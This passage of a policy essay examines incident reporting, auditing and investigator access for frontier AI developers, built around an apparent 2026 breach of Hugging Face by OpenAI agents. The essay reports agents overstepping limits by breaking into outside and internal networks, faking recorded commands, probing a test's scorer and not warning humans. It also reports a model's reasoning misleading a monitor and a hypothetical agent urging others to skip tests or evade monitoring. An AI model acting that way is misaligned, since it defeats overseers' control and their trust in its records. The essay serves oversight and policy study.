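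Such dates may slip, as they did under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed outside audits of internal controls at smaller listed companies, mainly because of their cost, and in 2010 Congress exempted those companies permanently. Frontier developers can afford an audit more easily, but even with money, it takes time to train people to do one. Brundage and his co-authors propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, so that a firm skilled in network security could start work without also being expert in biology.

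Auditors are also harder to punish when there are few of them. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement instead of seeking a conviction, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. If only two or three firms could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would hesitate to disqualify one of them.

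### Opinions that reassure too much

An audit can make people less safe if they stop worrying about something the auditor never examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one version of this an *abstraction error*, which means treating a correct finding about one part of a company as if it applied to the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Settings may change after the test, or parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

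An auditor could have made two of these errors in the case of the Hugging Face breach. An audit of the products on sale would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had also tried to isolate each agent from the others, so an auditor who tested one agent at a time might have found nothing wrong. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to assess the company as a whole, list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption fails.

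Auditors can also rely too much on what the company gives them. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to keep there. An AI auditor who reads a developer's summary of its tests without repeating any of them makes the same mistake, which is why AAL-2 includes repeating a sample.

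To keep auditors careful, Brundage and his co-authors want a body like the PCAOB to set standards for them and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the financial audits they inspected in 2023. That figure may not represent all audits, because the board does not choose all its inspections at random, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But these auditors had detailed standards and long experience, which AI auditors will lack at first.

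Lawsuits are the other main pressure on financial auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would largely remove it for licensed verifiers. If a catastrophic risk materialized in a model that a verifier had assessed, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, so a company that lost $1 billion of data could not sue. Those who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept work that might bankrupt them, but the bill gives careful and careless verifiers the same immunity. Congress could limit the immunity to verifiers whose reports clearly stated which systems and kinds of behaviour they had not examined.

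## How much access must auditors and investigators have?

A regulator can list the records that would reveal a familiar hazard, such as the emission readings a factory must keep. If nobody has defined the hazard, the regulator has to guess which records matter, and an auditor who sees only those records will miss what the regulator did not foresee.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI at first gave investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Greenblatt reports that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded commands until OpenAI supplied a much fuller set.

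Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal incidents the company missed. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached the internet during hacking tests, and found the three intrusions it disclosed in July (Anthropic, 2026). In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

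### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Broken promises and contradictory claims | Anything the company kept to itself |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | How staff made decisions, and who knew of a warning | Behaviour that nobody at the company noticed |
| Queries to a model | Whether a behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | What the model has already done, and how staff use it |
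| Logs, unreleased models and training data | What agents did, and possible causes in their training | Events the logs did not record; why managers failed to act |
| Permanent presence | Informal practice, and problems as they arise | Whatever the agreement excludes or the outsiders have no time to examine |

Documents and interviews let an outsider test a company's reasoning. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a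 major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer of an unreleased model would not have.

Access to the model itself can overturn conclusions drawn from documents. On 30 July, Anthropic described its three intrusions as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and said that its own earlier claims about what the model believed had been too strong. An outsider with only the transcript might have made the same mistake. One kind of automated monitor that Anthropic tested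 on the transcript also made it, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot see by questioning a model.

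Four developers gave METR unusually direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without the company's permission, but not to make them very hard to remove. According to The Decoder, METR wants more access than this for a full investigation after an incident. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

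### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July 2026, 16 days after the attack ended. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigators had seven questions to answer:

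- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and repairs. They also did not examine whether the breach was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The period they examined excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own network.

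By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found a definite or likely author for 99, so they could be about 95% confident that agents in their transcripts had written at least 95% of all the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity. The check could not detect agents that communicated outside the board.

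This material let the investigators explain much of what the agents were doing. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in learning how the test's scorer worked, although the investigators had no time to check that count in detail. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six briefly considered warning a human, but none did. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Someone drawing up a list of documents in June would not have thought to ask for evidence of this behaviour.

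The conditions of access weakened the findings in two ways. First, most transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Second, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not question it or run the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5.

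The agreed scope was a more serious limit. In July, Arnold and Llerena had written that policymakers needed to know about the agents' prompts and safeguards, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how quickly it had detected the breach and told those affected, and what it would change before restarting its tests. The investigation covered the prompts but almost nothing about the company's conduct. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job, but that their report did not really address OpenAI's organizational failures.

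The investigators also knew that embarrassing OpenAI in the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have begun to act on these pledges.

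METR began work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Accenture's independence is open to doubt for other reasons. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

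METR is investigating Anthropic's four intrusions under another agreement. The terms are broader than OpenAI's were in July. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, tests and internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week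 review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme, which no law required, but argues that its terms fall short of Altman's promise.

The main restriction is that Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She made these criticisms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that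 no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also may not publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer told an assessor that a manager had ignored a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement. Early evidence of an undefined hazard is often informal, like the OpenAI team's sighting of an improvised message board in May.

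Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a law that gives evaluators access to staff should also protect the staff who answer them.

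Even generous access terms are of limited use to a small team. METR has six people at Anthropic, and a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six can audit a frontier developer. If each read 100 transcripts every working day, they would read about 150,000 a year, or 0.03% of the number Anthropic scanned. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on software to choose what they read. They again risk finding only what somebody thought to search for, although they can change the search when something looks odd.

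### Who can demand answers after an incident?

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but transport companies cannot refuse an accident investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created the NTSB in the 1960s to investigate aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can inspect wreckage, take records and subpoena witnesses. It cannot fine anyone or make safety rules, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts to an investigation, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions.

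The United States tried a weaker version for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. The board had members from government and industry but no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. It still produced a severe report in 2024, which found that Chinese hackers' intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable. Microsoft corrected an inaccurate public account of the cause after repeated questions from the board. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An administration could weaken a board created by statute by leaving seats empty or cutting its budget, but it could not abolish the board without Congress.

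AI has no equivalent of either board. California's SB 53 gives Cal OES no new power to search a company's logs or question its engineers. New York's office could require follow-up reports, but a company would still choose what to put in them. State attorneys general have stronger powers when they suspect a violation. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI after the breach and sued the company in November. The suit describes the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it is a poor way to learn about a failure that broke no rule, because it concerns alleged wrongdoing and gives the defendant a strong incentive to say as little as possible.

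The EU's AI Office has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. These provisions do not expressly let the Commission question employees, and it is uncertain how far they cover models that a company has not put on the market. The Commission also decides whether to investigate.

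The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency but would not give the department an express power to subpoena records or witnesses after an incident. The Secretary might therefore have to rely on the developer's own account when deciding whether to suspend a model. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier could supply some of the missing information. Congress could let the department get this information from other developers by allowing subpoenas after any critical safety incident and any near miss above a stated level of seriousness.

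### Preserving the evidence and checking the repairs

Even an investigator with a subpoena may find that evidence has been lost. Parts of the OpenAI agents' transcripts disappeared when the agents' software environments reset, and the transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

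GovAI recommends that governments specify what data developers must preserve. A rule based on this case would cover timestamped records of each agent's actions, network logs, monitoring alerts and staff messages about those alerts. Developers would have to store the logs where agents could not edit them and keep a working copy of every model involved, with whatever security was necessary, so that investigators could test it later. The duty to preserve should begin when the event is detected, because routine deletion might remove the records before anyone decides that the event is reportable.

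GovAI also wants more reliable *attribution*, meaning a way to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face had no way to identify OpenAI's agents. Agents could attach an identifier to their requests to outside systems. An agent that had escaped its limits might remove the identifier, so developers would also need records of outgoing traffic to compare with a victim's logs.

GovAI wants independent investigations of serious cases, and it wants somebody to check that developers make the fixes they promise. The NTSB offers a partial model, because the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and the board tracks whether anyone has acted on them. The investigators at OpenAI could not check the company's fixes because these were outside their scope.

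### Secrets, security and the emergency response

Trade secrets and security weaknesses are much better reasons to limit what investigators publish than to limit what they see. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version of the METR and Redwood report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

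That statement was a useful safeguard, but it worked only because OpenAI had agreed to it. Apollo's contract likewise bars redactions requested merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a compulsory system, an official or a court could settle disputes over redactions, and a company would have to show what harm publication would do. Investigators working for the government should see the unredacted version regardless of the outcome.

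Every additional person with access to model weights could steal them or be targeted by hackers. Few investigations require taking the weights off site, however. Outsiders can test a model on the developer's own computers, and OpenAI's assessors will work in a secure environment at its offices. But working on site makes research harder. The METR and Redwood team found further examples of agents' reasoning but failed to collect them before leaving, and could not access the data from outside. A company could reduce this problem by keeping a sealed archive on site that investigators can reopen until they publish.

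Investigators can also hinder engineers who are trying to stop an attack. OpenAI's researchers answered the outside team's questions during what the team called an unusually busy period, and the company at first preferred not to spend time rebuilding a complete set of transcripts. Arnold and Llerena's proposal of a simple notice first and a full account later would help here too. The law could require a developer to preserve evidence at once and admit investigators within a fixed period, perhaps a week after containment. It should also set a final deadline for access, because a company that did not fully understand an incident could otherwise claim for months that it was still containing it.

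## How open-ended can a legal duty be, and who narrows it later?

In July 2026 OpenAI had to judge whether the breach of Hugging Face demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". California law allows a fine of up to $1 million for failing to report an event that meets this test. State officials later agreed that the breach did not meet it. If they had disagreed, OpenAI could fairly have objected that the law did not make clear what it had to report.

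A broad duty suits hazards that nobody can describe in advance, but a developer should be able to tell what the law requires before being punished for breaking it. American courts limit how vague a duty may be, and careful drafting can keep a law well within those limits. If somebody has the power to change the definition, they can then make it more exact as they gain experience.

### Fair notice and vagueness

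Constitutional due process requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid or demand. A court can strike down a law as *void for vagueness* if people have to guess at its meaning, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". It did so because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then decide how much risk was enough. The court said that phrases such as "substantial risk" are usually acceptable when a judge applies them to what somebody actually did. California's deception provision falls between the two, because a developer must decide what a real event shows about an imagined catastrophe.

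But California's penalty is civil, and courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws and business regulation than in criminal law. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Businesses can study a rule in advance and ask officials what it means. A law is also less likely to be too vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

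A company may escape a penalty under a valid law because it had no warning of how an agency would interpret that law. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the company could not have worked out that reading from the text. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against Fox and ABC because the Federal Communications Commission had changed its policy after the broadcasts.

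These decisions suggest that courts would probably uphold a broad civil duty to report, but that a regulator could not safely impose fines based on a surprise interpretation of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials might decide that every escape from a test network is a "loss of control". They could apply that reading to later escapes, but a fine for an earlier one would be open to challenge.

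### When a required report is compelled speech

The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, so a company can challenge a duty to disclose information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. It is uncertain how far this lenient test extends beyond advertising.

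In 2024, a federal appeals court found at a preliminary stage that two California requirements to report more than facts probably violated the First Amendment. One required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. California pointed out that these assessments were confidential, but the court did not accept that this took them outside the amendment.

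Both laws concerned lawful speech on websites, but a report that an agent broke into a server describes conduct. The duty to say what a system did, and when, is therefore probably the part of an AI reporting law least open to challenge. A duty to explain why the event demonstrates catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge, because it requires an opinion. Limiting the first notice to facts would reduce the legal risk.

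### Penalties for mistakes and for concealment

SB 53's fines depend on the severity of the violation, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2025), a law firm's publication. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law's ban on false or misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the law has no similar exception for a developer that reasonably decides an event is not reportable.

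The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, with larger penalties. Because the U.S. House text counts each day of a continuing violation separately, a developer that reported 90 days late would face a maximum of $90 million, whether it made an honest mistake or hid the event. A court could choose a lower figure, but unlike Representative Moran's bill, the Act does not direct it to consider good faith.

A legislature could instead set penalties according to how the developer behaved:

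| What the developer did | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Decided that a doubtful event was not reportable, recorded its reasons at the time and kept the evidence | An order to report, but no fine |
| Had no procedure for deciding, or kept no record | A modest fine |
| Ignored a published ruling that similar events count | A larger fine that grows daily |
| Hid or destroyed evidence, or lied to the regulator | The maximum fine, with criminal charges for deliberate acts |

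Companies might abuse the first row by having a lawyer write a plausible excuse for every event. The regulator could discourage this by inspecting these records and comparing them across companies. A developer that kept rejecting the kinds of events its competitors reported would find it hard to claim good faith.

Developers also need somewhere to ask about doubtful cases. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission answer some companies' questions with *no-action letters*, which say that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the facts are as described. An AI regulator could offer something similar and publish its answers without naming the developers. A developer can't wait weeks for an answer when a report is due in three days, so filing a short factual notice should protect it from a late penalty while it waits.

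This is another reason to combine a broad trigger for the notice with a narrow one for the full report, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. A developer unsure whether an event meets the broad trigger can send the notice anyway, which takes a few hours. The full report takes much more work, but it is required only for events that the law describes more precisely.

The FRONTIER Act already reserves its heaviest penalties for breaking a specific order. An emergency order must name the developer and the model, describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity" and state the restrictions. Violating it can cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. A developer that receives such an order can hardly claim it didn't know what the law required.

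### Who can change the definition

A legislature has the clearest authority to change a definition, but it often acts slowly. It can let an agency change the definition by rule. The agency must then normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons for the final version. Guidance is quicker to issue, but it cannot create a new legal duty. A technical standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. A fixed review date requires someone to reconsider the definition, but that person may have no power to change it.

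Legislators need to state clearly which terms an agency may define. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Courts now decide for themselves what a law means, but they still respect a law that expressly gives an agency the power to define a term.

| Law or bill | Who can change what counts as an incident | Other powers to adjust the duty |
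|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature | Cal OES can accept an equivalent federal standard; the Department of Technology recommends which developers to cover |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, though a new state office can add detail by rule | The office can require follow-up reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU's legislators for the Act; the AI Office leads revision of the Code | The Commission can move the compute threshold |
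| FRONTIER Act | Congress | The Under Secretary can require more information in reports and raise the coverage thresholds |
| Moran bill | Congress, or the Commerce Secretary by adding categories | The Secretary decides which developers to cover |

An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general make rules about which developers it covered. Amendments removed that power and left only yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which may include criteria based on what models can do and new thresholds for computing power or revenue. The attorney general's power did not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the department's review does not either. California could add that definition to the review, so that the department could draw on Cal OES's summaries of incident reports.

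New York's office, which Matias and Zhang call DIGIT, can go further. Its rules could explain what evidence shows an increased catastrophic risk, but they could not remove a statutory condition such as injury. In a memo on the state's new regulation, Matias and Zhang warn that no standards exist for AI incidents. They want New York to develop standards for reporting and analysing incidents, because companies' disclosures will otherwise be unreliable. New York normally allows at least 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, so even a simple clarification takes months.

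The EU's AI Act directs the AI Office to help review and adapt codes of practice, particularly as new standards emerge. Revising a code is easier than amending the Act, but a company that dislikes the new version can decline to sign it.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rule-making authority that Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls "narrow". It does not cover defining "loss of control", the bill's most important phrase, so a court would probably settle the meaning after a dispute. Arnold and Llerena favour a limited power to refine definitions. Congress could add one, modelled on the bill's provision for raising thresholds. Under that provision, a new threshold cannot take effect until 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations, so developers get fair notice.

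### From an unexplained event to a settled rule

Suppose that in January a fictional developer, Hazel, discovers that one of its agents left a message in a shared file telling later agents to skip a slow test, and that some of them did. The agents had instructions to work separately. Nobody has been harmed, and Hazel cannot explain why the agent left the message.

| When | What officials know | What developers must do | What the law can punish |
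|---|---|---|---|
| January | One unexplained case | Send a short notice of any unexplained breach of an agent's limits | Failing to send the notice, or hiding facts |
| June | Three developers have seen similar messages | Keep sending notices; guidance gives the behaviour a name and suggests what to record | The same, because guidance adds no duty |
| The following March | 300 cases, of which 294 were harmless | Prepare for a new rule that takes effect in September | The same until September, then breaking the new rule |
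| A year later | Two messages have helped agents escape | Obey a new ban on letting agents write to storage that no monitor reads | Running agents without that monitoring |

The March rule requires developers to count harmless messages in a quarterly report, but to report a message promptly and in full if it tells other agents to evade monitoring or leave their network. If the rule had applied to the first 300 cases, developers would have written six full reports and included the other 294 in their quarterly counts.

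Moving a behaviour to routine reporting could hide a change for the worse, as can happen with known drug reactions. The rule should therefore require prompt notices again if a developer's quarterly count doubles or a new type of message appears. It could also expire after two years unless the regulator found that the counts were still useful. The FRONTIER Act has a stricter expiry rule for final emergency orders, which lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts.

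The eventual ban is on running agents without monitoring the storage they use, a decision the developer controls. A fine for every message an agent left would give developers less reason to look for messages.

### Whether agencies or developers will misuse the process

An agency that can revise a definition may extend it further than legislators intended. The Moran bill leaves considerable room for this, because the U.S. House of Representatives text requires only that the Commerce Secretary's additions relate to "serious harm" to national security or public safety. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Adding one type of escape to a reporting form is unlikely to be such a decision, but using the same clause to license AI models might be.

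Legislators can reduce the danger by stating what a new category must have in common with the existing ones, and by requiring public comment, written reasons and court review. An agency can also use its power to weaken a duty. Officials can only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which prevents them from expanding the duty but not from weakening it. Congress should therefore also list some reportable events, such as the theft of model weights, that no agency may remove.

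The other worry is that developers will write the definitions to suit themselves, since agencies depend on them for technical information. Developers can influence a legislature too. The California committee's analysis says that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" narrowed the reportable incidents in SB 53. The latest amendments appeared less than a week before the committee's hearing, and the analysis warns that some advocates might not have had time to respond.

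Rule-making at least gives critics a published proposal and time to answer it. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for documenting and minimizing conflicts of interest. If the regulator published anonymized notices, outside researchers could check a company's claim that some behaviour was harmless. These measures would reduce developers' influence but not remove it, because developers would still have far more information and lawyers than their critics.

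### Preemption before a federal system works

Under the Constitution, Congress can *preempt*, or override, state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform standards in place of what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls "a fifty-state patchwork". Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said at a December 2026 debate that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker for incident reporting by frontier developers, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way.

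The bill as introduced could leave a period with no working duty. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to create a channel for incident reports. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states could lose their powers that day, while the federal channel might not open until 28 August. Developers would have until March 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that its existing law survives. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such obligations, and Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws.

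The bill bans state duties and is supposed to replace them with federal disclosure duties. If a court struck down the federal duties as compelled speech, the ban might survive and the gap could become permanent. Courts usually keep the valid parts of a law when they can, and nothing in the bill would automatically restore the states' powers.

The sponsors' June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill dropped that time limit. Even three years was too long for 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who signed a letter against the draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had proposed a state law requiring incident reports within 15 days. It failed after the White House told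 the state senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrict state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation overrides conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits challenging the law.

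Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her outline of a revised bill, whose full text she had not released by the end of the month, would make the federal rules a floor. State laws that protect people better would survive, but somebody would have to decide which ones do. For example, Illinois requires a broader audit than the original federal bill but defines an incident more narrowly, so it is unclear which is more protective overall. Comparing them duty by duty would keep the Illinois audit and replace the Illinois definition.

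A floor alone would not close the gap in timing. Congress could let each state duty continue until the matching federal duty is in force, and revive the state duty if a court blocks the federal one. Developers might have to follow two sets of rules for some months. To limit the extra work, once the federal channel opens, states could accept a copy of any federal report that contains everything their own laws require.
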